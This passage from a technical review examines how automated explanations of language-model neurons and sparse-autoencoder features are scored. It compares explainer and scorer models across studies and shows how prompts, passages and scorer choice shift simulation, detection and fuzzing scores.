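They used neurons from GPT-2 XL and kept GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. One sample was random, and another contained only "interpretable" neurons, whose published explanations had scored above 0.35. Five authors also rated explanations of interpretable neurons from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The last column of the table uses 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI designed to have a known explanation. It shows how similar the explainer's answer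 was to that explanation, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of sentences.

| Explainer and prompt | Simulation, random neurons | Simulation, interpretable neurons | Human rating | Similarity to known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.842 |
| GPT-3.5, Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 | 0.856 |
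| GPT-4, Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 | 0.866 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4's explanations of random neurons scored 0.025 higher than GPT-3.5's. With the Summary prompt, which has a clearer layout, the gap disappeared because GPT-3.5's score rose and GPT-4's hardly changed. Researchers who used only the original prompt would have attributed the gap to the models. GPT-4, the stronger model, was evidently less affected by the original prompt's awkward format.

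Which explainer is better also depends on the measure. On interpretable neurons, GPT-3.5 had the higher simulation scores with both prompts, but people rated GPT-4 higher, and GPT-4 came closer to the known answers on the puzzles. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the largest gap in simulation scores, 0.293 against 0.225, since the standard errors are around 0.005. The simulator, a close relative of GPT-3.5, may have been better at applying GPT-3.5's phrases, or GPT-4 may have written more specific explanations that a weak simulator could not use. Lee and colleagues did not test either possibility. The human ratings may not be comparable between explainers, because the raters compared prompts within one explainer at a time and may have used the scale differently for the two models.

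More information in the prompt did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues found that adding activation values to the list of tokens lowered GPT-3.5's scores compared with Summary. Several groups tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the explainer to reason step by step before it answers. EleutherAI found that it led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations. In Paulo and colleagues' later experiment, it left Llama 70B's median fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered the detection score from 0.74 to 0.73.

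The choice of example passages affected the scores of individual features more than the medians. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the most strongly activating passages, the median fuzzing score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for passages from the whole activation range. Two features changed more, in opposite directions, although the same Llama model wrote all four explanations. For the first, Llama saw only the top passages and wrote about buffers as things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For the second, Llama recognised descriptions of food in the top passages, and its explanation scored 0.89. With the wider sample, it wrote a vague phrase about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57.

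### Fine-tuning and repeated attempts

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has shown that training can turn a small model into a strong explainer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o-mini first wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. The team scored these with a simulator they had trained for the purpose, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring ones. The tuned model wrote 25 candidates per neuron, and the team used the best candidates for 8,000 neurons to train an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

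This 8B explainer scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini that had supplied its training data. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, an untuned Llama of the same size had scored clearly lower than the 70B version. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to an explainer's strength. Fine-tuning also improved GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, without adding parameters. The untuned version would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the tuned version achieved with 50.

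However, the same simulator selected the training examples and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from phrases that suit this simulator rather than describe neurons better. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not understand.

The number of attempts matters because the same explainer can produce both good and bad explanations of a neuron. Choi and colleagues show five candidate explanations for one neuron. The best, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The others scored 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. Using one attempt would give an average score of about 0.25 on this neuron, while keeping the best of five would give 0.86. Across 2,000 neurons, the average best score followed a power law in the number of attempts, rising quickly at first and then more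 slowly. A curve fitted to the first 25 attempts correctly predicted the scores for up to 50. Two studies that use the same explainer and scorer can therefore report different scores because one sampled more explanations per neuron.

Some newer explainers test and revise their explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes an explanation for a feature of Gemma 2 2B, checks it against the feature's real activations, receives a critique from a language model and tries again. This extends OpenAI's revision step into a loop. It makes the explainer harder to specify, because its strength depends on the number of rounds and the quality of the critique as well as on the underlying model.

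### Explanations written by people

Choi and colleagues also compared their automated explanations with those of a human expert. Four people first explained a few neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores, one of the paper's authors, then explained 100 random neurons. The expert saw the same example passages as the automated explainer and could use the simulator to test and improve each description. The expert spent six hours on the task, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, and made about three attempts at each. The tuned GPT-4o-mini generated 25 explanations per neuron. For both the expert and the model, the best attempt was chosen using one set of passages and given its final score on another.

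The automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated explanation scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. Since Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on automated descriptions, they repeated the scoring with an untuned Llama 3.1 70B. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated explanation scored higher on 65 neurons. Both averages fell by about 38 per cent, as one would expect if the 70B simulator is less precise but equally so for both kinds of explanation. There is therefore little sign that the tuned simulator was biased toward the automated style.

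Choi and colleagues showed that cheap automated search can beat a few minutes of expert work on this score. But the automated method had 25 attempts and the expert had three, though the expert could learn from each one. With one attempt each, the outcome might have been different.

Human explanations have scored above, about level with or below model explanations, depending on the study. Better explainer models account for part of this variation, but the people also worked under different conditions. OpenAI used paid contractors, whereas the expert at Transluce knew about the score and tried to maximise it. EleutherAI cautions that people do not always write explanations to score well on fuzzing and detection, and that explanations people consider good may need a different metric. For example, "legal language" may be the most useful summary for a reader but lose points for leaving out the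 exact tokens.

"Human level" is therefore not a fixed standard for comparing two studies. Even within Paulo and colleagues' table, the human explanations tie with Llama 70B's on detection but lead by 0.07 on simulation. The human explanations may have been more specific about which tokens activate the feature and how strongly, which matters more in simulation than in detection's yes-or-no test.

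### Explainers that take activations as input

The explainers described so far work only from text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers that receive the subject model's internal vectors directly. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer's input, where a word's vector would normally go, and asked what the direction encodes. The explainer received no example passages. They trained it to reproduce existing explanations from Neuronpedia.

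The hypothesis was that a model trained to explain itself does better than other models trained to explain it. The subject was Llama 3.1 8B, and the test used 1,550 features held out of training. Each explanation received a simulation score, and GPT-4.1-mini also rated how closely it matched the Neuronpedia label on a scale from 0 to 1. A harder test replaced single features with full activations, which are the subject's whole internal vector at a given token. None of the explainers had trained on full activations.

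| Explainer | Match with label, features | Simulation, features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained conversion | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

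The subject model explained its own full activations far better than the larger Llama 70B or Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, did. On features, it scored only slightly better than Llama 70B on label match and no better on simulation. The claim that a model explains itself better than other models do therefore holds mainly for full activations, which the explainers had not trained on.

Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, did just as well as the subject itself. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely the explainer's internal vectors resemble the subject's. The two rows for the 70B model support this. Its vectors have twice as many dimensions as the subject's, so a linear map has to convert the subject's vectors before the 70B model can use them. The 70B model did badly when this map started from random values. Its score on full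 activations rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when Li and colleagues first trained the map to bring the subject's vectors close to the 70B model's own vectors for the same text. The 70B model was no more capable the second time, so its low score was at least partly due to input format. Better conversion might close more of the gap, and Li and colleagues did not try the pre-trained map on Qwen.

Similarity also reduces how much training an explainer needs. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 per cent.

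The labels used for training and judging are imperfect. The self-explaining model's answers had slightly higher simulation scores than the Neuronpedia labels it had learned to imitate, 0.45 against 0.43. A person reviewed 100 answers that the judge had scored 0 and attributed over 40 per cent of them to poor labels and about 27 per cent to clear errors by the explainer. One label described a feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature fired on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer had correctly identified comparisons and contrasts.

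These results complicate the usual advice to hold the explainer fixed when comparing subject models, because an explainer that takes activations as input can be strong for one subject and weak for another. Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, scoring explanations only by how well they matched the label. Gemma scored 0.43 when explaining itself, its instruction-following version scored 0.57, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.34. The instruction-following version scored highest even though its vectors may differ slightly from the subject's, so similarity between explainer and subject is not the only thing that matters.

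A comparison of the two subjects thus depends heavily on who explains them:

| Choice of explainer | Llama 3.1 8B as subject | Gemma 2 9B as subject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B for both | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Each subject explains itself | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Each subject's instruction-following version | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Llama's features look easier to explain in every row, but the difference is twice as large in the first row as in the last, although the subjects and their features are the same. Differences in label quality may account for some of the difference that remains. Using one explainer for both subjects favours the subject it resembles. Using a matched explainer for each subject removes that bias, but the scores then come from two different explainers. Text-based explainers may be less exposed to this problem because they receive the same kind of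 input whatever the subject. Li and colleagues' experiments do not show whether such explainers also do better on models like themselves.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains explainers that take feature vectors as input. Each explainer is based on an instruction-following model whose internal vectors have the same length as the feature vectors. The subject models are Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each, the study compares its own explanations with text-based ones from Neuronpedia, including some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and uses GPT-5.4-mini for all evaluations. In one test, a language model writes new passages from an explanation, and the study checks whether they activate the feature. Because the evaluation model is fixed, explainers can be compared on the same subject model, but a difference between the two Gemma models could still come from their different explainers.

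## Experiments that change the scoring model

To isolate the scorer's effect, researchers give several models the same explanations and test passages and compare how well each predicts the unit's activations. Any difference in scores comes from how the models apply the explanations.

### Larger scorers on the same explanations

Paulo and colleagues compared three scorers on the Gemma 2 9B features from their explainer experiment, using the explanations Llama 3.1 70B wrote. The table gives the median scores.

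| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing the 8B scorer with the 70B one raised all three scores, but replacing the 70B scorer with Claude raised only the simulation score. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to simulation being harder. Once a detection scorer applies an explanation as well as its wording allows, a better model can't raise the detection score, but it may still raise the simulation score.

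The rise from 0.29 to 0.33 is somewhat uncertain because the simulation scores again come from only 100 features. It is supported, however, by the fact that simulation scores correlated slightly better with all the other types of score when Claude was the simulator, as one would expect if Claude made fewer errors.

The choice of scorer also changes how the methods compare on price. Because simulation benefits from a stronger model and fuzzing does not, Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the price of fuzzing with Llama 70B to that of simulation with Claude. Simulation then costs almost 50 times as much as fuzzing, instead of about five times.

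Claude and Llama 70B have similar median detection scores, but Claude's scores are more spread out. The middle half lies between 0.58 and 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama. If Claude simply followed the explanations more faithfully, all its scores should be further from chance than Llama's, and its lower quartile should not be lower. Claude may apply the wording more strictly, so that loose explanations score lower with Claude than with Llama.

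It is too early to conclude that detection and fuzzing have reached their limit, because Paulo and colleagues changed only one model at a time. They tested Claude's explanations with Llama as the scorer, and Llama's explanations with Claude as the scorer. A strong explainer's precise explanations might score higher only when the scorer is also strong enough to use them. Testing this would require upgrading both models at once.

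The 8B row may contain an error. Its fuzzing and detection medians, and the four quartiles that Paulo and colleagues report with them, are identical to those for the 8B explainer in the earlier experiment. But in that experiment the 8B model wrote explanations for the 70B model to score, and here the roles are reversed. A copying error in one of the tables is more likely than six figures agreeing to two decimal places by coincidence. The 70B entries also match, but they should, because both tables describe the same pairing of models. The simulation quartiles differ between the tables, so that column seems unaffected.

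If the error is in the scorer table, the size of the 8B scorer's effect on fuzzing and detection scores is unknown. The direction of the effect is better supported. Paulo and colleagues state in their text that a smaller scorer lowers both scores, and EleutherAI had found in 2024 that the scorer's size affected both scores on GPT-2 features.

### Agreement between scorers and with people

A weaker scorer may still rank features in the same order as a stronger one. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate across features and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one model's scores into another's.

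Such a correlation is possible even if the small scorer is biased against a whole group of features. Suppose it scores simple features 0.02 lower than the large scorer does and complex features 0.10 lower, and each group makes up half the sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, roughly what Paulo and colleagues' quartiles imply, the two scorers' results would still correlate at about 0.96. But the small scorer's measured gap between the average simple feature and the average complex one would be off by 0.08.

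Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs also allow a comparison of scorers. Chen drew 500 random features of GPT-2 small and recomputed the accuracy of each run from the stored verdicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. Chen used one explanation per feature and each model had 500 runs, which implies that both models scored the same explanations. The gap of 0.05 is then almost entirely due to the scorer, and the Llama 70B scorer had not reached a general ceiling for fuzzing, at least on these features.

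On a separate set of 50 features, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.858, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.841 and Llama 70B 0.790. This comparison is less clean because the same Gemini model was run more than once on some features. The difference of 0.017 between the Gemini versions is also too small to show that the older one was better. In all these runs, simple rules can score highly on the test items without the explanation, so the results compare scorers on the same items but do not measure how well each one uses explanations.

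EleutherAI inspected fuzzing results by hand and found that the scorer, Llama 3 70B, did well on passages with correct marks but "utterly" failed to classify those with wrong marks. The researchers suspected that the task was too hard for the model. A scorer that accepts nearly every mark has a balanced accuracy near 0.5 even when the explanation is good.

Comparing scores with human judgement can help show whether a higher score is also more accurate. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

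The ratings covered only 81 explanations, so the 95 per cent margin of error on these correlations is roughly 0.12 to 0.17, and the order of the three is uncertain. All three clearly agree with people better than embedding scores do. They also do better than surprisal scores, which had a correlation of only 0.34. Surprisal scores measure how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages. The ratings were used to compare types of score, not scoring models, so they don't show whether Claude's higher simulation scores are also closer to human judgement.

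### Fine-tuned simulators

Researchers can get a stronger simulator by choosing a larger model or by training a small one. Choi and colleagues needed to score many explanations for each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the original method too slow. It required a large model, and its prompts were long because every token of the passage came with a separator and a placeholder for the missing activation.

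They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read an explanation and an ordinary passage and predict an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token, instead of the next token. The input needs no instructions or solved examples.

Training a simulator ideally requires accurate explanations. If the explanations are poor, the simulator sees many cases in which the explanation has little to do with the activations, and would learn to make cautious predictions. Accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand, so Choi and colleagues trained in two stages:

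1. They took about 2,100 neurons, with separate sets of passages for positive and negative activations. Each set held 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones. They paired every passage with a randomly chosen candidate explanation, which gave about 105,000 training examples, and trained a first simulator on these.
2. They used the first simulator to pick the best candidate explanation for each of 2,000 new neurons, then trained a second simulator on those explanations. The second simulator produced the scores they reported.

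This procedure avoids hand-labelling but is somewhat circular. The first simulator determines which explanations count as accurate, so its biases can carry over to the second.

The automated explanations averaged 0.61 with the second simulator but only 0.38 with an untuned Llama 3.1 70B, although the second simulator is the smaller model. This gap is more than three times the one between Llama 8B and Claude in Paulo and colleagues' simulation results. Part of the gap may be due to prompting, since Choi and colleagues did not try to improve the 70B model's prompt. A scorer's size is therefore a poor guide to the scores it will give, as was also true of explainers.

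Some comparisons gave the same result with both simulators, including the one between automated and human explanations. Choi and colleagues also compared two formats for the explainer's examples, a list of tokens with activations and ordinary text with the active tokens highlighted. The highlighted format scored higher with both simulators. Testing both was necessary because the tuned simulator had been trained on explanations produced with the highlighted format.

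Tuning can raise a simulator's score without improving its use of the explanations, because training can also teach it which tokens tend to activate units in general. In an extreme example from Chen, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters was trained on Neuronpedia excerpts and reached a simulation score of 0.526 on features held out of training. The same encoder trained without explanations still reached 0.438. Most of these excerpts have the strongest activation in the middle, which the encoder could learn to exploit. On ordinary passages, where the peak could be anywhere, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

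Choi and colleagues did not centre their passages on the peak, so their simulator could not use the peak's position as a shortcut. A version of the simulator trained without explanations would show how much of the 0.61 score depends on them.

A tuned simulator may also be tied to one subject model. Choi and colleagues' simulator shares the subject's tokenizer, and it could not score explanations that mentioned the markers used to format a chat, such as the one that begins a message, until the researchers added new tokens to its vocabulary to represent them. Transluce has since released another 8B simulator, which scores explanations of features in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher comparing different subject models would have to either train a simulator for each, which changes the scorer along with the subject, or use one simulator on subjects it was not trained for.

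### Seven simulations of the same 400 neurons

Chen compared several simulators on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release. Each simulator received GPT-4's explanations and the passages OpenAI had used to score them. The release already included GPT-4's predictions. The main alternative to GPT-4 was Jev, a commercial "typed decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Jev rated each token's match to the explanation on a scale with a verbal description for every level, and Chen used the expected level as the predicted activation. Laya is an open model of the same type.

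| Simulator | Mean simulation score |
|---|---|
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.197 |
| Jev, four-level scale | 0.191 |
| Jev, two-level scale | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.125 |
| Laya, 322 million parameters | 0.012 |
| Laya, 421 million parameters | 0.000 |

Every row uses the same neurons and explanations. Both Laya models did about as well with explanations of other neurons, so they were not using the explanations at all. A researcher who saw only the Laya scores might wrongly conclude that GPT-4's explanations were worthless or that the neurons had no describable pattern.

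With the ten-level scale, Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, and the mean difference of 0.037 is about six times its standard error. The 8B Llama's mean score is 0.035 below GPT-4's, but the Llama scored higher on 182 neurons, so GPT-4's advantage comes mainly from large differences on some neurons.

Jev's mean score is 23 per cent higher than GPT-4's, but its median is 71 per cent higher (0.169 against 0.099). If Jev were more faithful to the explanations by the same factor on every neuron, both would be higher by the same proportion. Jev therefore seems to gain most on neurons where GPT-4 scored low. The effect of switching from GPT-4 to Jev would then depend on the neuron, and multiplying by a constant could not correct for it.

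Jev has an obvious advantage over GPT-4 because it rates each token with the whole passage available, whereas GPT-4 had only the text up to that token. When Chen limited Jev to the same text on 100 neurons, its score fell only from 0.185 to 0.182. Jev may also have been trained on some of the answers, which is harder to rule out because OpenAI's data have been public since 2023 and Jev's training data are undisclosed.

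#### Scores within and between passages

Simulation scores pool the tokens of all passages, so a simulator can earn credit in two ways. It can identify the tokens that activate the unit within a passage, or it can predict more activity in some passages than in others. Chen separates these contributions with the formula

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w + \eta\hat\eta\;r_b .$$

The first term is the within-passage contribution, where $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each one's passage means. The second term is the between-passage contribution, where $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage means, weighted by passage length. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passage means, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The two terms add up exactly because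 deviations from a passage's mean sum to zero, so they cannot correlate with anything constant within the passage.

In the earlier example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" received a simulation score of 0.76. The numerator of the correlation was 104, of which 96 came from within passages and 8 from between them. Dividing these two parts by the correlation's denominator gives 0.70 and 0.06, so nearly all of the score came from identifying the right word.

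Suppose a simulator predicts 2 for every word in the three passages that contain "stop" and 0 for every word in the fourth. These predictions don't identify which word activates the feature, but they still score 0.21. That is higher than GPT-4's average on the 400 real neurons, although a four-passage example is not otherwise comparable with them.

Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, with 0.027 of that lead coming from the between-passage part of the score and only 0.010 from the within-passage part. On OpenAI's top-and-random sets, the between-passage part mainly measures how well a simulator tells top passages from random ones, which is close to what a detection test measures. Jev was also better within passages, with an average $r_w$ of 0.165 against 0.143. But its predictions varied more from passage to passage, with an average $\hat\eta$ of 0.393 against 0.296, which gives the between-passage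 term more weight.

Jev's lead also depends on the type of correlation. OpenAI's standard score, on which Jev is ahead, uses ordinary correlation, which depends heavily on a few large activations. Rank correlation, also a reasonable measure, uses only the order of the activations and so gives more weight to the many small ones. When Chen used rank correlation, GPT-4 averaged 0.083 and Jev 0.074, a difference that could be due to chance. With Jev's four-level scale, GPT-4 was ahead by 0.016, which is less likely to be chance.

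#### The question and the passages

The way Chen asked Jev the question mattered as much as the choice of model. The two-level scale lowered Jev's score on the neurons by 0.019, half of its lead over GPT-4. In a separate test on 49 features of GPT-2 small, Chen removed the token's text from each question and left only its position number. Jev could still look up the token in the passage, but its score with the four-level scale fell from 0.50 to 0.34. A study that names its scoring model but not its question format therefore omits a detail that can change the score by about a third.

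The gap between two scorers also depends on the test passages:

| Units and passages | Jev | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama as a share of Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons, OpenAI's passages | 0.197 | 0.125 | 63% |
| GPT-2 small features, ordinary 64-token passages | 0.331 | 0.194 | 59% |
| The same features, Neuronpedia's 17-token excerpts | 0.478 | 0.386 | 81% |

The last two rows use the same features, but the smaller model comes much closer to Jev on the short excerpts. These excerpts contain fewer tokens that could mislead a simulator, and their strongest activation is usually in the middle. A conversion factor estimated on one type of passage would therefore be wrong for the other.

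On yes-or-no tests, a scorer's result also depends on how readily it answers yes. On fuzzing items for 50 features of GPT-2 small, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.797, about the same as Llama 70B's. Chen counted an answer as yes if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.5. Jev ranked a correctly marked item above a wrongly marked one 95 per cent of the time, so it distinguished the items much better than its balanced accuracy suggests, and a different cut-off would probably have raised its score. Two scorers may differ in balanced accuracy because one uses the explanations better or because one answers yes more readily.

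### Models that rate how well a passage fits

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with four measures and examined which models are good enough to compute them. Clarity measures whether passages that a language model writes from the explanation activate the unit more than ordinary text does. For the next two measures, the model rates ordinary passages as 0 if the described concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Responsiveness measures whether passages rated 2 activate the unit more strongly than passages rated 0. Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations are limited to passages rated 2. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the subject model write more about the concept.

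To choose a model for this work, Puri and colleagues had several models rate passages for explanations of Gemma 2 2B features. They used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference. The table shows how often each model matched them, broken down by GPT-4o's rating.

| Model | GPT-4o said absent | GPT-4o said partly present | GPT-4o said clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
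| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

Agreement with GPT-4o rises with the size of the Llama models, and Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than 8B are probably inadequate. They describe Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini as comparable, but GPT-4o mini more often agrees that a concept is absent, while Llama 70B more often agrees that it is clearly present. Their ranking therefore depends on the measure. Over all passages, GPT-4o mini matches GPT-4o about 88 per cent of the time and Llama 70B about 84 per cent. Under balanced accuracy, which gives the "absent" and "clearly present" classes equal weight, Llama 70B scores 91 per cent and GPT-4o mini 86 per cent.

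Errors on the "absent" passages can matter most because these passages are so common. GPT-4o rated 243,233 passages as absent and only 19,716 as clearly present. Llama 8B gave a different rating to 18 per cent of the "absent" passages, or about 44,000. Some of these received a 1, which Puri and colleagues' procedure discards, but if half received a 2, the false examples of a concept would outnumber the true ones.

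A scorer that agrees with GPT-4o is also not necessarily accurate. Puri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the reference because of its strong benchmark results, and did not use human ratings in this comparison. GPT-4o mini comes from the same company and may share some of GPT-4o's errors, which would inflate its agreement.

Puri and colleagues also used their measures to check explanations that score well in simulation. From Choi and colleagues' explanations for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they selected the top 10% by the tuned simulator's score. These were only marginally better than the rest in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity. Choi and colleagues scored explanations mostly on the strongest activations, so a neuron's weaker responses to unrelated text would hardly have affected the score, whichever simulator they used. The results therefore do not necessarily mean that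 the simulator misread the explanations.

Newer models still score some explanations differently. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that writes hypotheses about features, including what they do to the model's output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the hypotheses for 250 features, and GPT-5.6-Sol then judged them again from the same evidence and rules, without seeing the first verdicts. They agreed on whether a hypothesis passed in 87.1 per cent of cases for the Output score, which concerns effects on the output, and in 80.4 per cent for the Functional score. Some agreement would occur by chance; for example, two judges that each passed 80 per cent of hypotheses at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. These are not detection or simulation scores, but they suggest that the choice of judge still matters with recent models, and more for some scores than for others.

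### Scorer size and autoencoder size

Researchers use explanation scores to make decisions such as how large a sparse autoencoder should be. Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, and also tested the model's neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored all the explanations. The table compares the differences in score between these autoencoders and neurons with the effect of changing the scorer.

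| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: Llama 8B to Llama 70B | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Autoencoder: 16,000 to 131,000 features | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Neurons to the larger autoencoder | +0.14 | +0.15 |

If the 8B figures are right, the choice of scorer affects scores at least as much as an eightfold increase in the autoencoder's size. If one study scored the larger autoencoder with Llama 8B and another scored the smaller one with Llama 70B, the larger autoencoder would get 0.70 on fuzzing and the smaller one 0.73, and both would get 0.70 on detection. A reader comparing the studies would wrongly conclude that the smaller autoencoder does better on fuzzing. The same mismatch would not hide the advantage of autoencoders over neurons, because the larger autoencoder's 0.70 on fuzzing would still be higher than the neurons' 0.62.

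Paulo and colleagues used the same scorer throughout, so a change of scorer cannot explain their result. But Puri and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma 2 2B, using GPT-4o mini as the evaluating model. When they increased the autoencoder's size from 16,000 features to 65,000, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. Scores for Neuronpedia's explanations followed the same pattern. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to name the exact concept.

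The type of test may account for part of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues warn that random non-activating passages rarely reveal whether an explanation is too broad. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", few random passages will contain "stop", so the explanation "the word 'stop'" separates activating from non-activating passages almost perfectly. A larger autoencoder has more of these narrow features, and overly broad explanations of them could score well on detection. The larger autoencoder lost most on clarity, which is a more demanding test because passages written from an overly broad explanation would often fail to activate the feature.

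The studies also differ in subject model, explanations and evaluating model, any of which could contribute to the reversed result. Scoring both pairs of autoencoders with both methods and the same evaluating model would show whether changing the type of test is enough to reverse the result.

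## How much score variance comes from the evaluation procedure

Besides choosing an explainer and a scorer, researchers have to choose a text collection, draw example passages from it and settle on one wording for each explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much several of these choices change the scores of the same features, and compared these changes with the differences between types of sparse autoencoder.

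### Five experiments on two subject models

The subject models were Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million parameters, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion. The team studied features from one layer of each and ran five experiments, each varying one choice:

| Experiment | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (mixed text, also used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
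| Draw | Five random draws of 10 passages from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | The original explanation and three rewordings |
| Architecture | Three types of autoencoder: standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka |

The default setup used the Pile, the ten most strongly activating passages, Gemini Flash as explainer and a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. A Matryoshka autoencoder instead arranges its features in nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every experiment, so the study does not measure the scorer's effect. Each condition covered 100 to 267 features, normally with ten activating and ten random test passages per feature.

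Each explanation received a simulation, detection and fuzzing score, plus a version of Puri and colleagues' purity score, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are limited to the described concept. The simulation score may not be the usual one. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as token-level, but in their printed prompt, the scorer is told to give one number per passage. If the scores come from that prompt, they only test whether the scorer can predict which passages activate the feature most. This would help explain why simulation scores averaged about 0.7 on Pythia, while Paulo and colleagues found medians of about 0.3.

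### Intraclass correlation

The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

If the features' stable scores have a variance of 0.03 and rescoring adds a variance of 0.01, the intraclass correlation is 0.75. By a common convention, values of at least 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor.

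The simplest way to estimate it from features that each have $k$ scores is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W},$$

where $B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores and $W$ is the average variance among the scores of a single feature. In the invented example below, three features receive a first score and then a second one under three different scenarios.

| Feature | First run | Second run: small changes | Second run: reshuffled | Second run: all lower by 0.30 |
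|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ICC with first run | | 0.96 | −0.65 | 0.60 |

With small changes, $B$ is 0.155 and $W$ is 0.0033, which gives 0.96. In the reshuffled run, the average is still exactly 0.50 but the best feature has become the worst, so a reader couldn't distinguish the two cases from the averages alone.

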